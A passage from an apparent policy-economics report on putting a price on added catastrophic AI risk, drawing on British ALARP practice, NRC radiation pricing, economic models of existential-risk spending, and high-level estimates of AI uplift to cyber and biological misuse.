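| £1.83 million | 2 | £183,000 | No |
| £1.83 million | 10 | £915,000 | Yes |
| £16 million | 1 | £800,000 | Yes |

The risk to any one neighbour is at most 6 in 100,000 a year, fairly close to the limit of 10 in 100,000, so an inspector could reasonably insist on a factor well above 2. Any factor above 4.4 would require the system. A factor of 10 raises the official value of £1.83 million to an effective £18.3 million, which is within Thomas and Waddington's range. So for the most serious public risks, British practice may be closer to that range than the official value suggests.

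If the accident would also cause £100 million of property damage outside the site, preventing it is worth another £100,000, which is more than the £91,500 for the lives. Discounting has a smaller effect. HSE uses an effective rate of 1.5 percent a year for safety benefits and 3.5 percent for costs, because it expects people to value safety more as they grow richer. Over 20 years, the lower rate reduces the £91,500 to about £79,000, and the higher rate would reduce it to about £65,000.

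A disproportion factor would be easy to add to a price on catastrophic risk. In the earlier release example, the safeguards cost $60 million and removed three micro-units of risk. At a price of $10 million per micro-unit, they would be worth $30 million, so an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject them. With a factor of 3, the developer would have to spend up to $90 million to remove the same risk, so it would have to buy the safeguards. The factor gives some protection against a price or risk estimate that is too low, but not against a risk estimate that is a hundred times too low.

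The British regulators HSE and ONR, however, don't accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument, and a company can't use one to avoid established good practice. In most cases, following good practice is enough to show that a company has met its duty, without any calculation. ONR expects much more detailed analysis when a technology is new and there is little good practice to follow, as with advanced AI. The 2025 edition of ONR's guide is shorter but keeps the same test.

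### British Rail's decision on automatic train protection

In December 1988 a crash near Clapham Junction in London killed 35 people. Faulty signal wiring caused it, but the public inquiry also recommended fitting automatic train protection (ATP) across the railway. ATP brakes a train if the driver goes too fast or is about to pass a red signal. British Rail agreed to install it and began trials on two lines.

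By 1994 British Rail had calculated that a national system of automatic train protection (ATP) would cost about £14 million for each death prevented. This was several times what the railway was then prepared to pay, and the government accepted that ATP was not worth fitting everywhere.

Seven people died at Southall in 1997 when a train passed a red signal. The train had Automatic Train Protection (ATP) equipment from the trials, but it was switched off. Two years later, at Ladbroke Grove, another train passed a red signal and hit an express head-on, killing 31 people. ATP would have prevented the collision. Thames Trains, which ran the train that passed the signal, had considered fitting ATP but rejected it after its own cost-benefit analysis.

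British Rail's analysis already counted the people expected to die in accidents that ATP could prevent, so the crashes do not prove that the calculation was wrong. Allowing for inflation, £14 million in 1994 was equivalent to more than £20 million in 2016, so ATP would have been a doubtful purchase even at Thomas and Waddington's much higher values. The same money could probably have saved more lives elsewhere.

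The railway's bigger mistake was taking so long to find a cheaper alternative. In August 1999, two months before Ladbroke Grove, the government required railways to install the Train Protection and Warning System by the end of 2003. This system is simpler than ATP and stops many but not all trains that pass red signals. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it compared an expensive safeguard only with doing nothing.

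Public anger after Ladbroke Grove also made the old calculation very hard to defend. A company can explain in advance why it will not pay £14 million to save a life, but few people will accept the explanation after 31 deaths. An AI developer would face the same problem after a catastrophe that fell short of extinction.

### A price on each unit of radiation

The closest working model of a price on added risk is the one the NRC uses for radiation. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, weighted by how much harm it does to the body. A person-rem is one rem received by one person, or a thousandth of a rem received by each of a thousand people. The NRC multiplies the VSL by the chance that one rem will eventually cause a fatal cancer:

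Price per person-rem = VSL × risk per person-rem

In 1995 the NRC multiplied a VSL of $3 million by a risk of 7.3 in 10,000, which included some allowance for non-fatal cancers and inherited disease. It rounded the result from $2,190 to $2,000. In 2022 it multiplied a VSL of $9.0 million by a risk of 5.8 in 10,000, which covered only fatal cancers, and rounded the result from $5,220 to $5,200 in 2014 dollars. The price more than doubled, even though the estimated risk had fallen, because the VSL had tripled.

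A single price per person-rem works because of the linear no-threshold model, a scientific assumption that cancer risk is proportional to the dose, however small. The hundredth person-rem therefore does as much expected harm as the first. A price per micro-unit of catastrophic risk doesn't depend on such an assumption, because each micro-unit of risk of the same catastrophe adds the same expected loss by definition.

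The inputs are uncertain even though scientists have studied radiation for decades. The 90 percent confidence interval for the cancer risk runs from 2.8 to 10 in 10,000. The NRC therefore tells its analysts to repeat their calculations with prices of $2,600 and $7,800, which are 50 percent below and above the main figure. It does not apply the price to doses high enough to kill a person quickly, because the price is for small risks spread over many people.

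The NRC's first price per person-rem was little more than a guess. In 1974 and 1975, the record of a hearing on routine reactor emissions contained values from $10 to $980. The commission found no consensus and adopted $1,000 as an interim value until somebody established a better one. The emissions regulation still contains that figure, and companies designing systems to treat radioactive waste must use it. Consumer prices more than quadrupled between 1975 and 2014, so the figure lost over three-quarters of its real value. The $2,000 figure from 1995 had no provision for inflation either, and the NRC did not adopt a formula for updating the price each year until 2022. A developer should probably include such a formula from the start, because inflation lowers the real value of a fixed price without anyone deciding to lower it.

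The NRC also prices the risk of accidents that have never happened. Engineers estimate the chance of an accident and the dose people would receive, and the NRC uses its price per person-rem to convert a reduction in that chance into dollars. Suppose a reactor accident would expose the surrounding population to one million person-rem. Lowering its probability by one in a million, or one micro-unit, prevents one expected person-rem, which the NRC values at $5,200. By the NRC's figures, the accident would eventually cause about 580 fatal cancers. The price excludes property damage, which the NRC has counted separately since 1995.

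In 1985 engineers used this method, at $1,000 per person-rem, to assess 80 possible safety improvements to a new General Electric reactor. The NRC also uses it when a plant applies to renew its licence. If an improvement costs more than it is worth, but no more than about two to five times as much, the staff look at it again in case the estimates are wrong. This resembles the British disproportion factor, except that the company doesn't automatically have to pay for the improvement.

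An AI developer could copy the multiplication easily enough, but nuclear engineers can at least study how often pumps and valves fail.

The price also has a limited role in nuclear regulation. The NRC must first ensure "adequate protection" of the public, and it uses cost-benefit analysis to decide on improvements beyond that level. To require such an improvement at an existing plant, its staff must generally show that the change would substantially increase safety and be worth the cost. The price therefore constrains both the regulator and the company, and people outside the company apply it.

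### The prices that nuclear companies set for themselves

Nuclear companies also use their own prices when deciding how to protect workers. The NRC notes that many value an averted person-rem at more than $5,200, for example when deciding whether to buy extra shielding or send in a robot. They do this voluntarily, in large part because of staffing. A specialist welder who reaches the annual dose limit can't do any more work in radioactive areas that year, and the plant may struggle to find a replacement.

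This is an internal shadow price in the strict sense used in optimisation, because it includes what the plant would gain from a slightly looser dose limit. It is also the best evidence so far that companies will put a price on a risk to life when making their own decisions, and even set that price above the official one. But the extra amount reflects the cost of skilled labour more than concern for the welder's health, and much of it would disappear without the dose limit.

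This suggests that a regulator's risk ceiling could help create an internal price at AI developers, as a company's own limit does when allowances are tradable. The regulator would have to measure the risk well enough to enforce the ceiling.

### The American proposal of 2026

American nuclear regulation has long had a principle similar to ALARP. Companies must keep radiation doses below fixed limits and also "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. On 15 July 2026 the agency published a proposal to remove ALARA from its regulations.

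The NRC decided to keep the model because it found no accepted alternative. It objects that, under ALARA, companies have come to feel obliged to make every possible reduction in dose, whether or not it is reasonable. It proposes replacing ALARA with a "graded approach", under which companies would have to do more as doses pass set thresholds. *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026) explains that a company would have to train workers likely to receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor those likely to receive more than 0.5 rem. The annual limit for workers would generally stay at 5 rem, though a company could exceed it in some years if it kept within a five-year total.

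Under the proposal, a company would have an acceptable reason to leave out a protective measure that costs more than $5,200 for each person-rem it averts, provided doses stay within the rules. Suppose new shielding costs $40,000. If it spares workers a total of 10 person-rem, it costs $4,000 per person-rem, which is below the threshold. If it spares them only 5, it costs $8,000 per person-rem, and the company could decline it.

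The annual limit for the public is 0.1 rem, about as much as ten chest X-rays according to Fortune (2026). A company could skip the analysis for projected doses below a quarter of that limit. Above that, it could use the same price of $5,200 per person-rem to decide whether to take further precautions. At that price, exposing one person to the full limit for a year counts as $520 of harm.

The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, has also complained that ALARA in practice means minimising doses whatever the cost (Zhang, 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*). The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sees no technical or practical basis for the change. Edwin Lyman, a physicist with the group, replied in the Fortune report that ALARA already allows trade-offs and that the NRC should improve it. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that "we're just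 removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). He expected little to change at existing plants.

A published price makes the rule clearer, but the NRC estimates that the proposal would save the industry only about $9.5 million a year, less than the Transportation Department's value for one statistical life. At $5,200 per person-rem, an extra 1,800 person-rem a year nationwide would cancel the saving. On the NRC's own terms, the proposal is therefore worthwhile only if doses barely rise, or if it speeds up new reactor construction enough to bring benefits that the estimate leaves out.

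The proposed test is also weaker than the British one because it has no disproportion factor, so a company can decline a measure that costs only slightly more than its benefit. The $5,200 figure is in 2014 dollars. With the Transportation Department's $14.2 million in place of the NRC's $9.0 million, the same multiplication gives about $8,200, and the company would have to install the $40,000 shielding even if it spared workers only 5 person-rem.

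The public had until 31 August 2026 to comment on the proposal. ANS's *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* notes that the NRC must respond to significant comments when it issues the final rule. In July, the NRC expected to issue that rule within months. The Energy Department, which regulates its own reactors, had already dropped ALARA without consulting the public.

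## Setting the price of one unit of catastrophic risk

The simplest way to price a micro-unit of catastrophic risk is to multiply the expected deaths by the value of a statistical life (VSL), much as the NRC does for radiation. About 340 million people live in the United States. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all of them means 340 expected deaths, and the Transportation Department values each at $14.2 million:

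340 × $14.2 million ≈ $4.8 billion

No agency or company is known to use this calculated price. It comes to only $14.20 per American, and the total is large because everyone shares the risk.

The company's owners have much less to lose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). One micro-unit of risk therefore costs the owners $1.75 million, by the same calculation used earlier for the $1 trillion company. Counting the lives of 10,000 employees at $14.2 million each would add only $142,000.

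The price for the American public is therefore about 2,800 times the price for the owners. In the invented example of a model release, the version with safeguards added two micro-units of risk and earned $340 million more than waiting. At the public's price, the charge would be $9.7 billion, so the company should wait. The release would pass only if it added no more than about 0.07 micro-units, or 7 in 100 million.

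### Jones's model of what society should spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, derives a similar price from a standard economic model. One representative person has an income *y*, spends *x* of it on reducing the risk of extinction and consumes the rest, *c*. Extinction may happen once, at the end of the period, with probability *δ*(*x*). The best amount to spend satisfies a first-order condition, meaning that one more dollar would cost exactly as much as it gained:

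*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *β* × *V*

The left side is the satisfaction the person loses by consuming one dollar less today. On the right, −*δ*′(*x*) is the amount by which that dollar lowers the probability of extinction, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life, and *β* reduces that value because it lies in the future.

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari rearranges the condition to show that −*δ*′(*x*) should equal 1 ÷ VSL. With Jones's VSL of $10 million, people should keep spending until the last dollar per person lowers the risk by one in ten million. A micro-unit is one in a million, ten times as much risk, so removing it is worth $10 per person, or $3.4 billion for 340 million people. This is less than the $4.8 billion above only because the VSL is lower.

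Jones wants to know how much society should spend in total, which also depends on how well the spending works. If *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, the condition becomes

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *Ṽ*

Here *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, *δ* is the risk itself, and *Ṽ* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. Consumption in the United States is about $56,000 a person, so *Ṽ* is about 180 if a life is worth $10 million. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious guess for *η* and 1 percent for *δ*. The product, 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, is 1.8 percent of GDP.

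In the full model, the risk falls as spending rises. The baseline risk is 1 percent, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The baseline also assumes that the danger comes after ten years and gives no weight to future generations. Jones finds that society should then spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers.

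| Assumption | Baseline | Lower value → share of GDP | Higher value → share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without any spending | 1% | 0.5% → 8.3% | 2% → 23.2% |
| Part of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 20% → 5.9% | 80% → 20.8% |
| Part of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes | 50% | 20% → 7.2% | 80% → 12.5% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million → 8.3% | $15 million → 20.2% |
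| Years until the danger comes | 10 | 5 → 16.9% | 20 → 10.2% |

More effective spending can lower the best budget, because a smaller sum then achieves most of the possible reduction in risk. Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or spending could do little to reduce it.

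These shares look too high for Jones's inputs. Spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years of consumption, or $88,000 a person. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. The reason seems to be a mismatch of units. The model compares ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption, but counts the cost only once.

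Counting the cost for all ten years lowers the best amount in the baseline to zero and the rough estimate from 1.8 percent to 0.18 percent. Large budgets are optimal again if the risk is higher. In a survey that Jones cites, the median estimate among AI researchers was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, with the other baseline assumptions unchanged, the corrected formula gives about 8 percent of GDP a year.

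The corrected baseline is zero largely because Jones assumes that safety spending works poorly. In the baseline, spending a year's American GDP, about $29 trillion, reduces risk by 2,500 micro-units, at an average of almost $12 billion each. The first few billion dollars would surely reduce risk by far more per dollar. Even 0.18 percent of GDP is about $50 billion a year, whereas the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent $10 million to $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. Spending has grown since, but Jones is probably still right that society spends too little.

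An AI developer can avoid most of this uncertainty because it needs only the price, not society's best total budget. The price depends on how many people might die and how much each life is worth. The developer can compare that price with the cost of its own safeguards, which was $20 million per micro-unit in the invented example.

### The lower price implied by asteroid defence

The economist Judith Chevalier doubts that society would pay so much. Replying to Jones in *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) points out that the usual VSL comes from risks such as car and aeroplane accidents, in which other people survive. A country also keeps most of the benefit of preventing such accidents, but it would share the benefit of preventing human extinction with the rest of the world.

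Asteroids are a closer comparison. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path. Chevalier puts the chance of an asteroid destroying the United States or a substantial part of it at 2.4 in a million a year, and guesses that NASA's programme has halved it. Over ten years, that is a reduction of 12 micro-units. The programme cost about $3 billion on a generous estimate, which implies a value per life of

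$3 billion ÷ (12/1,000,000 × 340 million) ≈ $0.74 million

Chevalier rounds this to $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a person who is ten years older when the danger comes. NASA paid about $250 million per micro-unit.

Chevalier acknowledges that the estimate is rough. About two-fifths of the risk comes from smaller asteroids that would destroy a city, and counting only the larger ones would raise the value to about $1.2 million a life. But NASA's new abilities should last longer than ten years, which would lower the value.

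A bigger problem is that the price someone pays for safety, as with the $30 smoke alarm, shows only the minimum it is worth to them. Chevalier deals with this by assuming that NASA could have bought more protection at the same rate, so its decision to stop showed how little the country valued further protection. If further protection would have cost much more, the low spending shows only that the protection NASA did buy was cheap.

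Even if Americans do pay this little, the right price could be higher. Chevalier suggests that spending may be low because people think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, because they find small probabilities hard to understand, or because countries leave the work to one another. Only the first reason would justify a lower price, and there is some evidence against it. In a 2023 survey, 60 percent of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA, and only 9 percent thought NASA should not do it.

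Free-riding between countries is the same kind of failure that an internal price is meant to correct between a company and the public. A developer that based its price on spending reduced by free-riding would repeat that failure in its own decisions. Chevalier accepts that Jones's figures may be right about what society should spend if extinction is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. The asteroid example suggests that a developer would face little public pressure to adopt a high price. But even $0.75 million per life gives a price of $255 million per micro-unit, about 146 times the owners' stake.

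### Where adding up small risks goes wrong

Multiplying a VSL by the number of people assumes that a large risk is many small ones added together. That assumption is reasonable for a release that adds five micro-units, which at $14.2 million a life comes to $71 a person, but it fails for much larger risks. By the same calculation, removing a 1 percent chance of extinction would be worth $142,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head, and removing a 10 percent chance would be worth $1.42 million, which most people don't have.

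People can't pay more than they own, so the amount they would pay per micro-unit to avoid a risk must fall as the total risk grows. The compensation they might demand for accepting a risk has no such limit, and someone might refuse any sum for a 10 percent chance of death. A developer adds risk to people who never agreed to it, so it should base its price on the compensation they would demand rather than on what they could pay. That is a reason to raise the price per micro-unit as the total risk grows.

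The right price for AI risk can also depend on what other catastrophes society has to pay to prevent. In 2015 the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed that preventing each of several catastrophes may be worth the cost when considered alone, while preventing all of them may not be. Suppose people would give up 30 percent of their consumption to prevent any one of four catastrophes. They can't give up 120 percent to prevent all four, and after paying for two or three they would find each further sacrifice much harder. A price for AI risk calculated alone could therefore be too high if society also had to pay for preventing nuclear war, pandemics and other disasters. The effect is very small at the scale of one company's spending on safeguards.

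The other dangers also make survival worth less, because people saved from an AI catastrophe might die in a catastrophe with another cause. Jones would include this through the discount factor *β* and expects a small effect if the other risks are small. Growiec and Prettner (2025) find in *The Paradox of Doom* that the risk of extinction makes people more impatient, so a greater threat gives them less incentive to invest in avoiding it. At an extinction risk of 1 percent a year, for example, a benefit 40 years away loses about a third of its expected value. A developer should leave the risk from its own models out of this discount, or the price would fall as the models became more dangerous.

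Martin Weitzman raised a different problem in his work on climate change. If the probability of ever-worse outcomes falls more slowly than their harm grows, the expected loss has no limit, and neither does the sum that society should pay to avoid it. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. A price based on deaths avoids this problem because the number of deaths can't exceed the number of people alive. But it leaves out catastrophes that people survive, such as a permanent dictatorship, and the people who would have been born later.

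Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies large spending on preventing catastrophes, even with no weight on future generations. A forum post, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, applies their method to a 2022 forecasting tournament. People with strong forecasting records put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2050 at 0.03 percent, or 300 micro-units. The post estimates that cutting that risk by 1 percent, or three micro-units, is worth $3.4 billion to the United States, or about $1.1 billion per micro-unit.

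The author had not checked the calculation, but the figure is close to what the inputs imply. It is lower than $4.8 billion because the post uses a VSL of $7 million and discounts the deaths by 3 percent a year as if they all happened in 2050. A company whose release might cause a catastrophe next year should discount very little.

Even modest concern for future people raises the price considerably. In one version of his model, Jones counts as many future people as there are people alive now. He values each future life at twice as much as the remaining life of someone alive today, because the average American has already lived about half of theirs. This triples the value of avoiding extinction. If every person who might ever live counted equally, the price would be so high that no profit could justify any added risk, and the developer would in effect be following a rule to minimise risk.

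The price also depends on whether people outside the United States count. If each of the world's 8.2 billion people is valued at $14.2 million, a micro-unit of risk to all of them costs $116 billion. Using each country's own VSL would give a lower price, since Chevalier puts European values at about half the American ones and values in poor countries are lower still. The American government usually values foreign lives less than its own citizens' lives, but its estimates of the harm from carbon emissions have valued them equally.

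| What the price counts | Price per micro-unit |
|---|---|
| The owners' stake in a $1.75 trillion company | $1.75 million |
| American lives at $0.75 million each (Chevalier's asteroid estimate) | $255 million |
| American lives at $7 million each, discounted from 2050 | $1.1 billion |
| American lives at $10 million each (Jones) | $3.4 billion |
| American lives at $14.2 million each | $4.8 billion |
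| The same, with future people counted as Jones counts them | $14.5 billion |
| All lives worldwide at $14.2 million each | $116 billion |

The highest of the public's prices is more than 450 times the lowest, but the difference doesn't always change the decision. In the invented release example, waiting was best at any price above $170 million, so all six prices lead to the same choice. A developer whose model could kill people everywhere has no good reason to count only Americans, so $4.8 billion is better treated as a minimum.

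### Deriving the price from a risk ceiling

A company can also set a price without valuing lives. It caps the total risk it adds, as with tradable allowances, and the price is the cost of removing the last micro-unit needed to stay under the cap.

Suppose project *i* would add *rᵢ* micro-units without safeguards, and removing *aᵢ* of them costs *Cᵢ*(*aᵢ*). The company wants the lowest total cost that keeps the remaining risk at or below a ceiling *R*:

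minimise Σ*Cᵢ*(*aᵢ*), subject to Σ(*rᵢ* − *aᵢ*) ≤ *R*

The standard method is to add the limit to the cost, multiplied by an unknown price *λ*:

*L* = Σ*Cᵢ*(*aᵢ*) + *λ*[Σ(*rᵢ* − *aᵢ*) − *R*]

At the lowest cost, a small change in any *aᵢ* leaves *L* the same, which means that

*Cᵢ*′(*aᵢ*) = *λ* for every project with some but not all of its risk removed

The last micro-unit removed must therefore cost the same in each of these projects. If it cost $90 million in one and $40 million in another, the company could save money by removing less risk in the first and more in the second. The common cost, *λ*, is the shadow price of the ceiling.

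A hypothetical company has two projects, a coding model that would add ten micro-units without safeguards and a biology model that would add six. The company's ceiling is eight, so it must remove eight of the 16. Removing *a* micro-units from the coding model costs 5*a*² million dollars, and removing *b* from the biology model costs 15*b*² million. The last micro-unit removed then costs 10*a* million for the coding model and 30*b* million for the biology model. Total cost is lowest when these are equal, so *a* = 3*b*. Since *a* + *b* = 8, the company should remove six micro-units from the coding model and two from the biology model.

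| Way of removing eight micro-units | Cost for the coding model | Cost for the biology model | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four from each | $80 million | $240 million | $320 million |
| Six from coding, two from biology | $180 million | $60 million | $240 million |

The price is $60 million per micro-unit. If the company charged both teams that amount, each would choose the cheapest safeguards for its own project, and together they would just meet the ceiling. A ceiling of four micro-units would raise the price to $90 million.

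This price depends on the ceiling and the cost of safeguards, but not directly on how bad the catastrophe would be, so comparing it with the public's price is a useful check on the ceiling. If removing one more micro-unit costs a little over $60 million and is worth at least $4.8 billion to the public, the ceiling is much too loose.

A government's ceiling may also reflect things other than harm. The AI Futures Project suggests, as one option, setting it at the level the United States could achieve alone if countries such as China did not regulate their own companies adequately. A price derived from that ceiling would fall if China moved faster, even though a catastrophe would kill just as many people. The group also warns that a monthly limit may not do enough to encourage long-term safety research. A price based on such a limit would have the same weakness unless the company also credited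 its teams for research that lowers risk in later years.

Nobody has measured what it costs an AI developer to remove a micro-unit, but economic models give some idea. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research while AI advances from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts. In the model, customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of their services over this period, or about 2.1 months' worth. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if it starts lower.

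These are reductions of 240,000 and 110,000 micro-units. If the services were worth $100 billion a month, an invented figure, the average cost would be about $0.9 million per micro-unit in the first case and $1.9 million in the second. Both are far below any of the public's prices. The starting probabilities are judgments, so the result shows only that safety costs much less than the public would pay if the danger is anywhere near that high. Gan also finds that each further cut to customers' computing power costs more than the one before, so the last micro-unit would cost more than the average.

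### Counting the benefits to outsiders

Charging a company for the harm it may do to outsiders while ignoring the good it does them would stop some releases that make the world better off. AI could speed up medical research, for example, and save people who never pay the developer anything. The decision rule can include such benefits:

*G* + *E* > *v* × Δ*r*

As before, *G* is the company's gain, *v* the price of a micro-unit and Δ*r* the added risk. *E* is the value to outsiders, beyond what customers pay, minus other harms such as higher electricity bills.

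Jones examined this trade-off for society as a whole in a 2024 paper, asking how much risk of extinction people should accept if AI raised economic growth to 10 percent a year. In Lashkari's summary of the model, using AI remains worthwhile as long as

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < *g* ÷ *δ*

where *g* is the growth rate and *δ* is the risk of extinction per year of using AI. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, the right side is 10. Lashkari puts the value of a year of life at about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption, so the gamble is worthwhile at first. As people grow richer, the value of staying alive rises faster than their consumption. When the ratio reaches 10, they should stop.

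The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, so growth stays attractive even as people get richer. If satisfaction levels off faster, becoming ten times richer adds too little to make up for a substantial chance of death. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises Jones's result as showing that explosive growth outweighs the risk only if utility is close to logarithmic or people expect to live much longer. Longer lives make such a difference because the risk of death is then weighed against extra years of life, which don't lose their appeal as people get richer.

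Growiec and Prettner (2025) are more cautious. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction. If the risk could not be reduced to zero, the planner would often prefer not to build AI that outperforms people at all economically valuable work. Very large consumption gains can reverse that preference, but only if the satisfaction from consumption has no upper limit.

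The philosopher Nick Bostrom is much more willing to accept risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Bostrom argues that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for the sake of people alive today, because they will all die eventually and a superintelligence might greatly extend their lives. The argument considers only people who already exist, and Bostrom cautions in the online version that an overall judgment would have to include other important factors. Many existing people also care about more than their own lifespan, such as whether their children and the rest of the world survive.

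An AI developer usually decides whether to release a model now or in three months, and seldom whether advanced AI should exist at all. *E* should therefore include only the benefits that the delay would change. Suppose AI will eventually lead to medicines that save 100,000 American lives a year. Bringing all of them forward by three months would save 25,000 lives. A micro-unit of risk means 340 expected American deaths, so the lives saved would offset the expected deaths from about 74 micro-units. This holds whatever the VSL, because the same value applies to lives saved and lives lost.

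One model would bring forward only part of that benefit, and much less if a rival was about to release a similar one. Suppose it brings forward a tenth, or 2,500 lives. In the invented example, releasing the model without safeguards adds five micro-units, or 1,700 expected deaths, and now looks better than waiting. Releasing it with safeguards is better still, because they cut the expected deaths to 680 for only $60 million and don't delay the release. Counting AI's benefits can therefore weaken the case for delay, but does little to weaken the case for safeguards that take no extra time.

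Jones's 2025 model assumes that society will develop AI anyway and simply spends money to make it safer, but Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect how AI develops. When a safeguard slows development, the developer should count the cost to outsiders as well as its own spending on the safeguard.

### How much risk a year of delay is worth

Dividing the value of having AI sooner by the price of a micro-unit gives the amount of risk a delay must remove to be worthwhile. If getting AI's benefits a year earlier is worth $480 billion to Americans, and a micro-unit costs them $4.8 billion, they should accept a year's delay whenever it removes more than 100 micro-units of risk, or 0.01 percentage points.

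A few people who follow AI risk closely have stated such rates informally. In one online discussion, a participant would accept 0.1 percent of existential risk, or 1,000 micro-units, to avoid a year's delay. The participant assumed that the US government was already acting strongly against the danger, and took into account the chance that delay would leave AI in worse hands. Without such complications, the same participant would accept only 0.002 percent, or 20 micro-units. Another participant guessed that society would endorse about 0.01 percent.

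At $4.8 billion per micro-unit, these rates imply that getting access to AI a year earlier is worth about $97 billion, $480 billion or $4.8 trillion to Americans, which is between 0.3 and 17 percent of a year's GDP. The largest figure is hard to interpret because it includes the dangers of waiting as well as the benefits of AI. All three rates apply to delaying advanced AI as a whole, so a company can't use them directly to decide whether to hold back a single model.

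Competing companies would demand far more safety in return for a delay. In the model of three racing labs, Gan calculates that each lab accepts another month's delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Cumulative hazard is the monthly danger added up over the whole period, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. If a common rule binds all three labs, a reduction of 0.25 points per month of delay is enough. That is still 3 points per year, 30 times the highest informal rate, because the rule is based on the labs' own losses and leaves out the public's.

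Suppose a month's delay would cost a single company $1 billion in profit. At the owners' price of $1.75 million per micro-unit, the delay is worthwhile only if it removes more than about 570 micro-units of risk. At the public's price of $4.8 billion, removing 0.2 micro-units would cover the lost profit, though the delay would also have to remove enough risk to make up for whatever outsiders lose by waiting.

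## Estimating how much risk a decision adds

The charge for a decision depends on the added risk as much as on the price. At $4.8 billion per micro-unit, an error of one micro-unit in the risk estimate changes the charge by $4.8 billion, which is 12 times the $400 million that the bare release in the invented example would earn.

Added risk is harder to measure than a tonne of carbon because it is the difference between two probabilities of an event that has never happened, and nobody can observe either probability. Experience improves the estimate very slowly. If each release adds five micro-units, developers would cause about one catastrophe per 200,000 releases. By a standard statistical rule, even 1,000 releases without a catastrophe would show only that the average risk per release is probably below 3,000 micro-units.

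Developers therefore have to do what nuclear engineers do, which is to break the accident into steps and estimate each one.

### The parts of a misuse estimate

Misuse is the easiest danger to treat this way, because an attacker has to follow a fairly definite path. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use four factors for each of nine kinds of cyberattack: the number of attackers (*A*), the attempts each makes in a year (*N*), the chance that an attempt succeeds (*P*) and the harm from a success (*H*). The harm that an AI model adds is then

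(*A*₁ × *N*₁ × *P*₁ × *H*₁) − (*A*₀ × *N*₀ × *P*₀ × *H*₀)

where 1 means with the model and 0 means without it.

The chance of success is usually a product too, because an attack must complete every step. An attack that needs five steps, each with an even chance of working, succeeds about 3 percent of the time. If AI makes one of those steps certain, the figure doubles to 6 percent. But if another step almost always fails, perhaps because it takes years of practice at a laboratory bench, the overall chance stays tiny however much AI helps with the others. Alternative routes raise the chance of success. An attacker with two independent routes, each with a 20 percent chance, has a 36 percent chance overall. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) warn in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that analysts who treat several alternative routes as one hard step will underestimate the risk.

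### A model of biological misuse

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025) estimates the chance that one person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. In the main scenario, developers have not yet added any safeguards, and AI enables an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. It also helps them plan an attack.

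| Group | People with enough money | Could make a virus in a laboratory | Would also succeed in the real world | Would try, per million people a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a laboratory PhD | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Righetti labels the fourth column as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the totals fit only if it is the share who would succeed.

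Without AI, the first row gives 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 × 0.3/1,000,000, or 0.006 successful virus releases a year. The three rows add up to 0.008. Righetti puts the chance that such a release becomes an epidemic at 20 percent, so the risk of an epidemic is about 0.16 percent a year. With AI, the same calculation gives 1.1 percent a year.

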